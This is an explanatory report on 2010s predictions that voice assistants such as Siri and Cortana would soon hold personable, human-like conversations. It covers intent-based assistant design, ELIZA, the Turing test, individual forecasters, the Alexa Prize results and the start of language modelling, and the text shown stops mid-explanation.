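# Forecasts of human-like conversation from voice assistants, and of AI that simulates people

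## What were Siri and Cortana, and what would count as talking like a person?

Siri and Cortana are voice assistants, programs that take spoken requests and answer aloud. Apple announced Siri on 4 October 2011 as a feature of the iPhone 4S (Apple, 2011). The beta worked in English, French and German, and could place calls, send messages, set reminders, search the internet and give directions. Apple had bought Siri the year before, according to *Speech Is a Key Component of iPhone 4S* (Klie, 2011). Microsoft showed Cortana at a developer conference in April 2014. It ran on Windows Phone 8.1, used Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and took its name from a character in the *Halo* video games, as Microsoft's *Weekend Reading* noted. Microsoft has since withdrawn Cortana.

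During the 2010s, several researchers, futurists and forum writers predicted that assistants like Siri and Cortana would hold natural, personable conversations within about ten years. A personable assistant is pleasant and socially apt throughout a conversation. It stays attentive, keeps a consistent character, remembers what the user has told it, and responds to the user's feelings. Some people also expected that AI that no one claimed had a mind would come close to simulating a human being. How bold these predictions were depends on how Siri and Cortana processed a sentence at the time.

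### From a question to a spoken answer

Siri and Cortana were intent-based assistants. Such a program has a fixed list of things a user might want, called "intents", and each intent has blanks, called "slots", for the details. *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (2024) describes this as the approach of the major industry platforms, including Dialogflow and IBM's Watson. An intent-based assistant handles the question "Will I need an umbrella in Dallas this weekend?", an example from Scientific American's *Move Over, Siri*, in six steps.

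1. Speech recognition. Software converts the sound of the question into text. Siri did most of this work, and most of the interpretation that followed, on remote servers and not on the phone, as Apple explained in an account of its "Hey Siri" feature.
2. Choice of intent. A classifier, which is a program that has learned from labelled examples to sort inputs into categories, assigns the text to a broad subject area or "domain" (here, weather). It then picks one intent within that domain, something like "get the forecast".
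3. Filling of slots. Another model tags the words that carry the details: the place is Dallas, the date is this weekend. If a necessary detail is missing, the program asks for it.
4. Action. The program sends the completed request to a weather service, which returns a forecast.
5. Scripted reply. The program drops the forecast into a sentence that a writer prepared in advance.
6. Synthetic voice. A text-to-speech engine reads the sentence out.

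Siri and Cortana both used models trained on data, so Scientific American undersold their software when it called it "a passel of if/then statements". *An Overview of End-to-End Language Understanding and Dialog Management* (Sarikaya, Crook and colleagues, 2016) describes how Microsoft trained a classifier for each of Cortana's domains. Another trained model then ranked the candidate responses, using more than 1,000 features of each. *Active Learning for Domain Classification in a Commercial Spoken Personal Assistant* (Chen, Sagar and colleagues, 2019) reports that Siri's equivalent, the "Domain Chooser", picked among more than 60 domains, and that Apple had some 870,000 training examples for it.

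People still wrote by hand the list of things the assistant could do, and much of what it could say. Apple employed comedy writers for Siri's jokes. Training helped the assistant recognise new wordings of requests on the list, but did not add to the list. Adam Cheyer, one of Siri's creators, told Scientific American that Siri could answer "Where does my sister live?" and "What's the weather in Boston?", but not "What's the weather where my sister lives?", because nobody had written the link between the two. Cheyer was promoting a rival product at the time, but Apple's own engineers later described much the same limit. Aas, Abdelsalam and colleagues (2023), in *Intelligent Assistant Language Understanding On Device*, point out that a flat list of slots and values can rule out requests such as "send a message to all the attendees in my next meeting".

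### Why a worried remark had nowhere to go

Some follow-ups did work. A Cortana user who had asked about the weather in New York could add "what about the weekend" and get another forecast. Sarikaya and colleagues explain that Cortana did this partly by carrying slots, such as the city, forward from the earlier request. After "find french restaurants in seattle", "how about chinese" changed the cuisine and kept the city. Apple's engineers added a component that rewrote a dependent question as a complete one. After a question about Barack Obama's age, it turned "What about his wife?" into "How old is Barack Obama's wife".

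Suppose the user hears that storms are coming to Dallas and says, "I'm nervous about the trip," without asking for anything. *Spoken Language Understanding for Conversational AI* (2022) describes intent detection as mapping a whole sentence to one of a finite set of classes, and none of the task classes covers worry. Cortana had a catch-all domain called "Web" for everything its specialised services did not handle, so the remark would have gone to a web search or a small chit-chat component. Siri's Domain Chooser had no class for requests outside its range, and Apple relied on other parts of the system to catch them.

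A writer could have prepared a kind reply to the word "nervous", but the assistant would have had the same trouble one turn later, because its slots hold a city and a date, with no record that the user is anxious or why. At Apple, Aas and colleagues deliberately gave their language-understanding model only the assistant's previous action and some system information, and left out the earlier state of the dialogue. Errands seldom need a long history, and a fuller record would have tied the training data to software that kept changing.

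The design worked well enough for errands. Sarikaya and colleagues had human judges rate Cortana's responses from 1 to 5 and counted a 3 or better as a success; 80% of the responses succeeded, or 87% when they left out requests that Cortana had no means of carrying out. For example, when asked to "Delete my 6am alarm", the software identified the intent correctly, found that the alarm service could not delete alarms, and showed web results. But the judges scored single pairs of request and response, so the figures don't measure how a conversation went. Users also often asked for other things. Just over half of a sample of about 444,000 logged requests belonged to the catch-all domain, though many of those were ordinary web searches and factual questions. In August 2016 a writer at OSnews compared Siri, Google Now and Cortana to a slow command line with very few commands, which was a fair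 description of their conversation but too harsh on how they handled errands.

### ELIZA and the ELIZA effect

ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, would have coped better with the nervous traveller. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, built it to converse by typewriter and explained how it worked in *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966). The program scans a sentence for keywords. Each keyword has templates for splitting the sentence into parts and rules for reassembling them into a reply. One rule turns any sentence of the form "I am BLAH" into "How long have you been BLAH", whatever BLAH means, so "I am nervous about the trip" becomes "How long have you been nervous about the trip". If the program finds no keyword, it makes a remark without content or returns to something the user typed earlier. It can therefore reply to anything, but it cannot fetch a forecast.

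The best-known version played a Rogerian psychotherapist, who largely reflects a patient's words back. Weizenbaum picked the setting because a therapist may seem to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a purpose in asking. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) traces the choice to Weizenbaum's search for a situation in which ignorance would not destroy the illusion of understanding.

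Bonard (2024), in *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?*, quotes Weizenbaum's later account of a secretary who had watched him work on ELIZA for months and then began talking to it herself. Weizenbaum was "startled" at how quickly and deeply people became emotionally involved with the program, including people who had every chance to know how simple it was. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter later named this the ELIZA effect. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) defines it as the tendency to credit systems that use natural language with far more complicated processes and abilities than they have, and argues that ChatGPT encourages it.

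The effect complicates any test of conversation, because a user's feeling of being understood is poor evidence of what a program can do, though much better evidence of whether the user finds it pleasant, which is part of what "personable" means. ELIZA's tricks would lose their appeal over a long acquaintance, but for a few minutes they made people feel understood, which the far more useful assistants of the 2010s mostly did not.

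### Weak AI, strong AI and the simulation of people

Whether a program that converses well also understands anything is a separate dispute, usually described in terms from the philosopher John Searle. His *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) distinguishes two claims about AI. Weak AI is the claim that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, for example by letting researchers state and test hypotheses more precisely. Strong AI is the claim that a computer with the right program "really is a mind" and literally understands.

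Searle did not object to weak AI, but he argued against strong AI with a thought experiment, the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man compares the shapes of the characters, follows the rules and passes other characters out. Searle supposed that the rules are so good that nobody outside can tell these answers from a native speaker's. The man still understands no Chinese, and since he does everything a computer running the program would do, Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Some critics replied that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, and he still would not understand Chinese.

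Searle allows that the answers might be perfect and argues only about what would follow. Somebody can therefore accept his whole argument and still predict that machines will talk exactly as people do. Predictions that "weak AI" will come close to simulating a person are of this kind, because they are about what the AI does and not whether it has a mind. Simulation here means reproducing how people talk, answer and choose, unlike brain emulation, which aims to copy the workings of a brain in software. The man in the room simulates a Chinese speaker in this behavioural sense, although nothing he does resembles what goes on in a Chinese speaker's head.

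The meaning of "weak AI" has changed a good deal since 1980. The Open University's course page *Weak artificial intelligence* quotes Searle's definition, then describes weak AI as practical engineering that aims at useful systems with limited intelligent behaviour. Many writers go further and use the term for "narrow AI", a program confined to one or a few tasks. A 2022 version of Wikipedia's *Weak AI* recorded both uses and described Siri and Cortana as good examples of narrow AI but not of weak AI in the older sense. The confusion matters when reading old predictions, because a narrow program could hardly simulate a person, who can talk about anything, and a program that could do that may still have no mind.

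### The Turing test

The classic way to judge a machine by its behaviour alone is older than Searle's paper. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) wanted to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too vague, with something people could try out. He started from a party game in which a man and a woman sit apart from an interrogator, who puts written questions to both and has to work out which is which. The man tries to make the interrogator guess wrong. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He expected machines to play the game rather well by about 2000.

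Researchers now usually ask the judge to tell a machine from a person, and the test comes in two forms. In a three-party test, the judge talks to a person and a machine at the same time and must say which one is human. The natural score is the win rate, the share of games in which the judge picks the machine as the human. Random guessing would give a win rate of 50%, so a score of 50% means that judges cannot tell the two apart, and a higher one means that they find the machine more convincing than the person.

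In a two-party test, the judge talks to only one partner and says whether it is human. The system's score is the share of its conversations in which judges say it is human. A score of 50% has no clear meaning on its own, because judges who expect few machines will call almost everything human. Suppose a program scores 50% and the same judges recognise real people as human 70% of the time. The program has fooled many judges but is still plainly distinguishable from a person. A two-party result therefore needs to be compared with the score for real people. The three-party test is generally harder for the machine to pass, because the judge can ask both partners the same question and compare their answers.

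Both forms reward a machine for imitating human weaknesses. In Turing's sample dialogue, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the reply comes after about 30 seconds and is wrong by 100. Turing acknowledged the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He answered that the objection would not matter if a machine could play the game satisfactorily.

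### Four different targets

"Talking like a person" can mean at least four things, and a forecaster may be right about one and wrong about the next.

Turing's target was text that passes for human. He had the answers typed so that tone of voice would not help the interrogator. For speech to pass for human, a program has to get the tone right as well as the timing, which includes when to start talking, when to murmur agreement, and how to react to an interruption. A program might write faultless dialogue and still be recognizable as a machine because it leaves two seconds of silence before every line.

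An assistant can be personable without passing for human. Siri's users know they are talking to software. They care whether it understands what they mean, remembers last week's conversations and responds decently when they are upset. A program could lose Turing's game on the first question by adding two large numbers instantly and still be good company. A program that fools strangers for five minutes by being curt and misspelling words might also be tiresome to use every day.

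AI that imitates a particular person has to meet yet another standard. A digital twin is a model that has data about one real person and is asked to answer as that person would. Researchers can check its answers against the person's own, or ask friends and relatives whether they recognise the voice. A reply plausible enough to satisfy any judge in a Turing test can still be quite wrong for that person.

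## Who predicted personable assistants within a decade, and why?

In 1950, Turing predicted that in about fifty years machines would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. In a three-party test, that means the machine wins at least 30% of the time. The forecast is more modest than its reputation suggests, because judges who are right 70% of the time can still tell machine from person fairly well.

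Turing guessed that the machine would need storage for about a billion binary digits (125 megabytes), and he expected engineers to manage that. He was more worried about writing the program. He reckoned that he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they discarded nothing. At that rate they would write about 1.1 billion digits (60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000). He thought "some more expeditious method" desirable, and suggested building a simple machine, something like a child's mind, and teaching it.

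Japan's trade ministry set a much shorter timeline. Its Fifth Generation Computer Systems project began in 1982 with a ten-year plan to build computers that would carry out many logical inferences in parallel, and its goals included casual conversation with people. The engineers built parallel computers, but the project ended in the early 1990s without a machine that could chat.

### Forecasts in the first years of Siri

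Eight days after Apple announced Siri, *Siri is the grandmother of Marvin the Paranoid Android* (Tweney, 2011) suggested that in ten years a computer without a voice interface would seem quaint. This was a modest forecast that people would routinely speak to their computers, whether or not the computers were good at conversation. Tweney had been talking to Norman Winarsky, who called Siri "real artificial intelligence" and said that the technology was only beginning. Winarsky was not a neutral source, since he ran the venture arm of SRI, the research institute where Siri began.

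The same month, *When Will True Artificial Intelligence Exist?* on Andrew Sullivan's blog, The Dish, quoted a writer's bolder forecast that conversation would emerge from Siri's stock of jokes and ready-made answers. Whenever an Apple engineer thought of a clever reply, every user would have it at once. Apple could also see what people were asking and write replies to the popular questions. The writer argued that an adult could eventually have what looked like an intelligent conversation with Siri over several turns, but gave no date.

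From early 2014, forecasters had a shared picture of the assistant they were waiting for, which came from Spike Jonze's film *Her*. In the film, Theodore, a lonely man, falls in love with Samantha, an operating system that starts out as his administrative assistant and, more or less, his therapist. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who had joined Google in 2012, reviewed the film in *Our personal AI companions of the future*. His website dates the review to 1 January 2013, which must be a mistake, because the film came out late that year. The Verge covered the review on 18 February 2014 in *Celebrated futurist Ray Kurzweil thinks Her will be a reality by 2029* (Souppouris, 2014).

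Kurzweil thought the film was right that software would be "believably human and lovable". Around 2020, give or take a couple of years, he expected something like the rude video-game character that trades remarks with Theodore. He expected something like Samantha in 2029, when he thought AI would reach human level. He also has a bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a machine will pass a Turing test by 2029. Once AI reached human level, he expected it to double in capability roughly every year, and he complained that Samantha develops much faster than this. He liked a scene in which the operating systems recreate the dead philosopher Alan Watts, and had written about making an avatar of a dead person from their writings, other things they left behind, and the memories of people who knew them.

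In the review, Kurzweil doesn't explain why 2029 is the right year for Samantha, beyond citing his "law of accelerating returns", the theory that technology improves exponentially. He also doesn't consider whether software might become lovable long before it became as intelligent as a person, though Weizenbaum's experience with ELIZA gave reason to think it might. The film offers little independent support for his timeline, because *Kurzweil reviews Her*, a short blog post of the same month, mentions that Jonze had named Kurzweil's work as an influence.

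Meanwhile three of Siri's creators, Dag Kittlaus, Adam Cheyer and Chris Brigham, had left Apple to found Viv Labs. The journalist Steven Levy described their plans on American public radio that August, in KAZU's *Meet Viv, A More Complex Siri* (2014). His example was a request for a cheap bottle of wine to go with lasagna, to pick up on the way to a brother's house. Viv was to break the request down and write its own code to link databases covering the ingredients of lasagna, wines that suit them, the brother's address, the route, and the stock of shops along the way. Siri's programmers had to write each link by hand.

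Levy had watched the prototype handle many requests in the lab. He thought the harder problems were commercial, because Viv needed other businesses to connect their services and a prominent place on phones that Apple and Google controlled. Scientific American later reported that Viv was a year from public release and that its knowledge and vocabulary would be "extensible and unlimited". Samsung bought the company in 2016. Viv's founders were promising an assistant that was far more capable of running errands, and their examples, such as roses for a mother and two first-class seats to New York, did not require it to be good company.

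### The forecasts of 2015

In February 2015, a contributor to LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, posted predictions for the next five to ten years in a thread called *Discussion of concrete near-to-middle term trends in AI*. The contributor described them as mostly straightforward extrapolation. Turning speech into text would become "essentially a solved problem", even with heavy accents and background noise. Intent-based assistants would become much more accurate and varied, and would take account of tone and emphasis. Users would be able to phrase requests "naturally and conversationally", instead of repeating them with growing volume and annoyance. They could ask whether to get a rash checked, or ask for something funny, which the assistant would choose using their personal history.

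The contributor still had in mind an intent-based assistant, which is less than Samantha, and expected language software to fall short on problems that require general intelligence. Another commenter asked about programs that form concepts, such as working out that a flat rock could serve as a chair. The contributor predicted little progress there because industry had no use for such programs, since people don't ask apps where they could sit.

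The contributor gave odds, which forecasters in this period rarely did. Another commenter wanted to enter the speech prediction on PredictionBook, a site where people record forecasts and score them later. The contributor replied with an 80% chance that speech recognition would be just below the level of a trained stenographer, and a 30% chance that it would be somewhat above that level in many languages. The contributor also gave a 98% chance that phone owners would no longer have to ask three times for directions.

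A sceptic in the thread offered "anti-predictions" that there would be no robot butlers within ten years and that assistants would "continue to be annoying and not very useful". The sceptic gave no separate argument about assistants, but argued while discussing computer vision and robotics that commercial successes come from arranging the task so that software can avoid the hard part, for example by controlling the lighting and camera angle in a factory. The same could be said of Siri and Cortana, which did well when a request fell within their list of commands. The argument implies that assistants would improve at such requests and stay poor at everything else.

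In March Hossein Eslambolchi, the head of Cyberflow Analytics, set out a five-year view in the World Economic Forum's *When will we be able to have a conversation with a computer?* (the Forum published it without endorsing it). Eslambolchi divided conversation into parts, including recognising speech, understanding it, keeping track of context and producing a spoken answer. He thought engineers could solve these one by one, but understanding was still missing. He argued that hand-written rules multiply until programmers can't cope with them, and that machine learning gathers statistics without supplying the meanings of words. He preferred engineered systems in which every piece works "in a predetermined way". An Australian company, Thinking Solutions, had prototypes that used a linguist's theory of grammar to convert sentences into meanings, and Eslambolchi expected such methods to make conversation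 with machines possible.

Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer then at Google, expected the approach that Eslambolchi rejected to work. In May he told The Guardian that Google was close to algorithms capable of "logic, natural conversation and even flirtation", according to Android Authority (2015). His group was working on "thought vectors", which represent thoughts as lists of numbers so that a network can learn how one thought leads to another by doing arithmetic on the lists. He believed this could give machines something like common sense within a decade. Hinton based his forecast on this particular mechanism, unlike the LessWrong contributor, who assumed a trend would continue.

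### The forecasts of 2016 and 2017

The shortest deadline came from *Open AI Ecosystem Portends a Personal Assistant for Everyone* (2016), part of a World Economic Forum list of emerging technologies published in Scientific American. It predicted that most people would soon be able to afford a digital personal assistant, "maybe even this year". The assistant would at first do less well than a human one but cost roughly a thousandth as much. The forecast relied on software learning the context that a good human assistant has, such as when the boss is stressed, bored or hungry. The Forum's experts thought software could learn this from messages, calendars, household sensors and even the bathroom scale.

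iTnews' *When we'll talk to computers (and they'll talk to us)* gathered several more predictions. The article has no date, but it almost certainly comes from the first half of 2017. It includes IBM's record word error rate of 5.5% in speech recognition, which IBM announced in March 2017. It also treats MindMeld, a maker of conversational software, as an independent company, and Cisco bought MindMeld that year, as the company's engineers recall in Webex's *Conversational AI at MindMeld*.

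James Canton, a futurist, told iTnews that general conversational AI would be everywhere in two to five years, "or sooner". He thought that cameras and other sensors would help, and that quantum computers and chips modelled on nerve cells would speed up progress. Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, said that within ten years people would converse with machines as if the machines were intelligent. He expected the improvement to come from data that users supplied. He also warned that people raise their standard for what counts as intelligent as they get used to what machines can do.

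Others in the article were more careful. Tim Tuttle, MindMeld's founder, said that no general-purpose understanding of language existed yet, but that the technology would support it in the near future. Rob High of IBM came closest to describing a personable assistant. He wanted Watson to detect a user's tone and lead the conversation along a "positive emotional arc". For example, if a customer asked for an account balance because they were worried about saving for college, High wanted Watson to find that out. But he gave no date, and he saw little value in reproducing a human mind in a computer.

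### The bet on *Her* and the year 2025

In 2018 the researchers Chris Welty, of Google, and Lora Aroyo bet on whether people would be using computers by 2025 as they do in *Her*, where Theodore dictates letters for a living and has Samantha sort his email. The argument in favour was that voice would by then be the standard way of using a computer, while the argument against was that speech is a poor way to work out together what somebody wants when the request starts out vague. They agreed to settle the bet by how much people talked to their devices, regardless of how clever the devices were.

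This makes the bet easier to judge, but it doesn't measure whether conversation is personable. Spoken requests for a kitchen timer would count in favour of voice, and typed conversations with a warm, attentive assistant would count against it.

The bet appeared in the first instalment of an *AI Magazine* column whose editors, the "AI bookies", collected wagers from researchers. In 2021 the bookies, Welty, Paritosh and Bollacker, looked back on the column and mentioned the bet but gave no data on how it was going. They do not appear to have announced a winner since the deadline passed. They usually judge a bet by the proportion of papers at major AI conferences that support each side, which would be weak evidence of how the public uses its phones. Welty was also one of the bettors.

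The bookies found few people willing to bet. They got their three full bets through what they called "direct, in-person arm twisting", and nobody challenged ten predictions by the computer scientist Eric Horvitz. They suspected that one obstacle was the even chance of being wrong in public. Canton and Eslambolchi ran no comparable risk, because neither gave odds or said what would prove his forecast wrong.

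The deadlines mostly fall between 2020 and 2029, though the forecasters were waiting for rather different things.

| Made | Forecaster | What they expected | By |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Turing | Judges right at most 70% of the time after five minutes | About 2000 |
| 2011 | Tweney | Voice interfaces taken for granted | 2021 |
| 2014 | Kurzweil | An AI companion like Samantha | 2029 |
| 2015 | LessWrong contributor | Assistants that accept natural, conversational requests | 2020–2025 |
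| 2015 | Eslambolchi | Conversation through engineered, meaning-based systems | 2020 |
| 2015 | Hinton | Something like common sense | 2025 |
| 2016 | World Economic Forum experts | Affordable, human-like digital assistants | 2016 or soon after |
| 2017 | Canton | General conversational AI everywhere | 2019–2022 |
| 2017 | Carpenter | Conversation with machines as if they were intelligent | 2027 |
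| 2018 | Welty–Aroyo bet | Voice as the standard way to use a computer (disputed) | 2025 |

### Falling error rates

The LessWrong contributor extrapolated from components that were steadily improving. The favourite example was speech recognition. Its usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of words a program gets wrong, leaves out or adds, as a share of the words spoken. At IBM's 5.5%, a program makes about one mistake in every eighteen words. If mistakes fell at random, it would transcribe a ten-word request perfectly only 57% of the time. Speech recognition therefore had plenty of room to improve, and improvement was bound to make assistants less irritating.

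But a conversation involves many such steps. Microsoft's judges counted 80% of Cortana's responses as successes. At that rate, again assuming that failures are independent, only about one in nine conversations of ten exchanges would have no failures. Even at 98%, nearly one in five would have at least one. People also mishear each other, but they notice and correct the mistake, which the assistants of the time did badly.

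In a side argument in the LessWrong thread, one commenter pointed out that the best image-recognition programs had been halving their errors every year and had just overtaken a person who practised for the test, with 4.94% errors against 5.1%. The commenter concluded that computers would soon beat people at all vision tasks. A mathematician who had worked for years on computer input devices replied that the kind of error mattered more than the number, since people were failing to name obscure breeds of dog while computers were missing objects that were small, partly hidden or at an odd angle. The mathematician had often seen devices that worked 99% of the time but were almost unusable because of the other 1%.

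A low error rate on one component is also no evidence about components that don't exist yet. A flawless transcript of "I'm nervous about the trip" would not have helped Cortana respond. In May 2016, Tuttle told SiliconANGLE (2016) that speech recognition would surpass people within eighteen months, but in the same interview he said most conversational bots fell short of expectations. Many of his customers had already tried to build one and failed.

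### Faster computers

Kurzweil's reasoning starts from hardware. Around 1995, he wrote in *Turing's Prophecy* that every calculator and computer since 1890 falls on an essentially straight line on a logarithmic chart, which means that computing power had grown exponentially for a century. A given sum of money bought 16,000 times as much computer memory as it had twenty years earlier, a doubling about every seventeen months.

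The trend in computing power was real, but Turing's forecast shows the limits of predicting from it. By 2000 the hard disk of an ordinary home computer held dozens of times the storage Turing had asked for, but nobody had a program that could use it to hold a conversation. A forecaster can use the trend to estimate when a machine of a given size will be cheap, but not when somebody will know what to run on it, so Kurzweil had to assume that the software would arrive on roughly the same schedule.

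A better version of the argument starts from Hinton's claim that neural networks worked poorly in the 1980s only because computers were too slow and datasets too small. If an existing method lacks only computing power and data, cheaper hardware does bring its success closer. In 2015, a well-informed minority suspected that this was true of neural networks for language. Eslambolchi knew that faster processors had revived deep learning, an idea from the 1980s, but took this as a reason to look for something newer.

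### Data from users

Carpenter hoped a chatbot would learn to talk from the people who talked to it, as Cleverbot was already doing. Before each reply, it compared up to fifty lines of the current conversation with past ones, and visitors had taken part in hundreds of millions of interactions since 1997, according to Communications of the ACM. Few other projects had such a record to draw on. But Carpenter told iTnews that letting Cleverbot talk about anything meant accepting that it would sometimes be inaccurate or sound crazy. A program that borrows its lines from many strangers will also struggle to keep up a single character, which is part of being personable.

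Carpenter was right about data but seems to have been wrong about how to use it. He told Communications of the ACM that it was a mistake to think chatbots with neural networks were fundamentally different from earlier ones. But a program that searches for the closest past conversation needs a similar one in its data, whereas a network trained on the same data can pick up patterns and produce a sentence that nobody has typed before. Steve Young's group at Cambridge was already working on assistants that learned from experience what to say next, without a script.

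Siri and Cortana had many more users than Cleverbot, but people mostly used them for errands because that was what they could do. Engineers could use the logs to see which requests failed and decide what to add, but the logs contained few good long conversations to learn from. The World Economic Forum's experts were counting on personal context, but a program may have data showing that its user slept badly and has a flight at six without being able to work out what to say about it.

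### More scripts and more connections

The writer quoted in The Dish expected that enough ready-made replies would add up to conversation. This might work for a single exchange. Siri's jokes were often funny the first time, and a team of writers can cover the thousand most common remarks. The approach fails when a reply depends on what came before. If a user might say any of a hundred things at each turn, which is a very low estimate, the writers would need up to a million replies (100 × 100 × 100) to answer sensibly in light of the last three turns. Carpenter, who had spent decades on the problem, thought the task "way too vast even for an army of Googlers".

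Apple also added features much more slowly than the argument assumed. *Turmoil Behind Siri*, a blog post that collects press reports about the company, quotes a New York Times account of a "clunky" database that made basic new features take weeks. According to another report in the same post, Apple's executives dismissed proposals to let Siri hold extended back-and-forth conversations. Siri's failure to become more conversational was therefore partly the result of a decision that nobody could have foreseen by extrapolating from the technology.

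Others hoped to improve assistants by adding services rather than more sentences. Soon after Siri's launch, developers and AI experts said in MIT Technology Review's *One Easy Way to Make Siri Smarter* that Apple could connect it to practically any web service. Siri had lost some abilities, such as booking cinema tickets, when Apple bought it. Viv took the idea to its limit by automating the connections. The plan was sound for errands, but even ten thousand services would not make an assistant better than Siri at answering somebody who has just had bad news.

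Eslambolchi saw why large sets of rules fail, but the meaning-based systems he preferred also depended on people to work out in advance how language maps onto meaning. The statistical approach he wanted to abandon produced the machines that learned to converse.

### Speech as a way to negotiate meaning

The objection to voice in the Welty–Aroyo bet doesn't depend on what AI can do. Somebody choosing a flight often doesn't know what they want until they have seen the options. Comparing ten flights on a screen takes seconds, but hearing them read aloud is tedious, and the listener forgets the early ones before reaching the end. Viv's founders seem to have accepted this in practice. When Kittlaus demonstrated Viv to Scientific American, he spoke his requests, but Viv listed the results on the screen, ranked by price or rating, and he completed the purchase with a tap.

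Still, people negotiate meaning by speech all day, including over the telephone, where they can't point at anything. This works because each person remembers what the other has said and can ask "do you mean this Friday or next?" The assistants of the 2010s could do very little of that, so their users' frustration is weak evidence against speech itself. *Finally, Voice Interfaces For The Home (Predictions 2026, #6)* reports that the writer's household bought four smart speakers and came to "kind of hate them", and that the speakers often couldn't answer a question like "what time is the Giants game tonight". That question needs no negotiation, so a better program could answer it by voice, but choosing between ten flights by ear would remain a chore however good the program became.

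## What made open-ended conversation with a machine possible?

An intent-based assistant picks a command from a list and reads out a prepared reply. To talk about anything, a program has to compose its own replies. Some researchers first tried a smaller change, keeping the list but letting the program learn how to use it.

### Learning which move to make

Steve Young, the Cambridge professor, worked part time on Apple's Siri team after Apple bought his start-up, VocalIQ, in 2015. In 2017 he told MIT Technology Review that assistants could improve a great deal through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and learns to choose those that earn a reward. A program that plays Go is rewarded for winning, while an assistant would try slightly different ways of doing something and get its reward from users' reactions.

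Suppose a program earns 20 points for booking the right flight and loses 1 point for each turn it takes. It estimates a 70% chance that the user said "Boston" and a 30% chance that the user said "Austin". If it books Boston at once, it scores 13 points on average (0.7 × 20 − 1). If it asks first, it takes two turns but books the right flight, so it scores 18 points (20 − 2). Booking at once scores higher on average only when the program is more than 95% sure. A designer could write that rule by hand, but the program can also learn it by trying both moves in many conversations.

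Reinforcement learning, as Young described it, suits errands such as bookings, which are either right or wrong. A chat can't be scored that way, and the program still chooses among moves that its designers have listed. Young expected "really significant progress" within five years. Satinder Baveja, a professor at the University of Michigan who worked on similar systems with IBM, thought such systems would remain confined to tasks like restaurant reservations and tech support. He did not expect Siri to communicate like a person in his lifetime. Young's five years ended in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. Reinforcement learning helped produce ChatGPT, but in a different role from the one Young had described.

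Vinyals and Le (2015), in *A Neural Conversational Model*, trained a neural network at Google to predict the next sentence of a conversation from the sentences before it. *The Rapidly Changing Landscape of Conversational Agents* (2018) explains that one part of such a network condenses the conversation into a set of numbers, and another part uses those numbers to give every possible next word a probability. After training on IT helpdesk chats, the model could solve a technical problem through conversation. When trained on film subtitles, it could do some simple common-sense reasoning but often contradicted itself. This is unsurprising, since the subtitles contained the lines of thousands of characters and the training didn't require it to stay consistent with any one of them.

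### The Alexa Prize

The Alexa Prize, a contest for university teams that Amazon launched in 2016, provides the best public record of how well machines could chat in the years between these experiments and ChatGPT. People with Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, could say "let's chat" to talk with one of the teams' programs, called socialbots. Amazon offered a $1 million research grant to the university of the first team whose socialbot, in the finals, earned an average rating of at least 4 out of 5 from judges and kept at least two-thirds of its conversations coherent and engaging for 20 minutes.

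In the 2018 finals, one person talked to the socialbot while three judges listened, according to *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018). The recorded duration was the time until two of the judges wanted the conversation to end.

The winners' figures come from Amazon's results for 2017, its announcement for 2018, Emory University's announcement (2020) and Amazon's interview with the 2021 winner. Emory's announcement didn't include a duration, and Amazon's announcement for 2023 included neither figure.

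| Finals | Winner | Average score (out of 5) | Average duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sounding Board, University of Washington | 3.17 | 10 min 22 s |
| 2018 | Gunrock, University of California, Davis | 3.1 | 9 min 59 s |
| 2020 | Emora, Emory University | 3.81 | – |
| 2021 | Alquist, Czech Technical University | 3.28 | 14 min 14 s |
| 2023 | GauchoChat, University of California, Santa Barbara | – | – |

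No team met the goal in any of the five rounds. Emora came closest on score, but scores from different years are hard to compare. Gabriel, Liu and colleagues report in *Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems in the Third Alexa Prize* that Amazon kept the 2018 winner running in 2020, with updated data, as a reference for comparison. During a week in June 2020, users gave it an average of 3.56. The best-rated program in the 2018 semi-finals had averaged 3.41, so some of the apparent progress probably came from users rating more generously. Many people were stuck at home at the time, and *Emory University Wins Alexa Prize Socialbot Grand Challenge* mentions users who told the teams they were happy to have a socialbot to talk to.

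Emora was a well-made example of the older approach. Its core was a state machine, a kind of flowchart in which the user's words determine the branch the conversation takes. Students wrote scripts about films, pets, sport, travel and the pandemic, and trained models to classify what users said and to rank possible replies. In *Emora*, Finch, Finch and colleagues (2020) explain that they wanted the program to exchange opinions and experiences as well as information. When the pandemic began, the team found that most users responded better to questions about how they were coping than to facts about the virus. Emora could thus converse quite well on subjects the team had prepared.

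To handle other subjects, some teams in the 2020 round added neural networks that generated replies. Two teams reported no benefit, while two others built the networks deeply into their programs. A year later, *Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems in the Fourth Alexa Prize* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reported that several teams relied on generated replies for remarks that their other components could not handle. Alquist would open with a prepared scenario, perhaps about a film the user had seen, and then let a network continue. When one user said that the children had disliked a film and asked why, Alquist was able to reply that this was strange, because it had thought it was a kids' film. In a few conversations, Alquist and the user discussed their respective partners, a topic nobody on the team had programmed.

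### Predicting the next token

Generation went from a fallback to the main method because of language models. A language model takes a piece of text and gives a probability to every token that could come next, where a token is a word or part of a word. To write a reply, the program picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given everything before it:

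P(reply) = P(token 1 | conversation) × P(token 2 | conversation, token 1) × P(token 3 | conversation, tokens 1 and 2) × …

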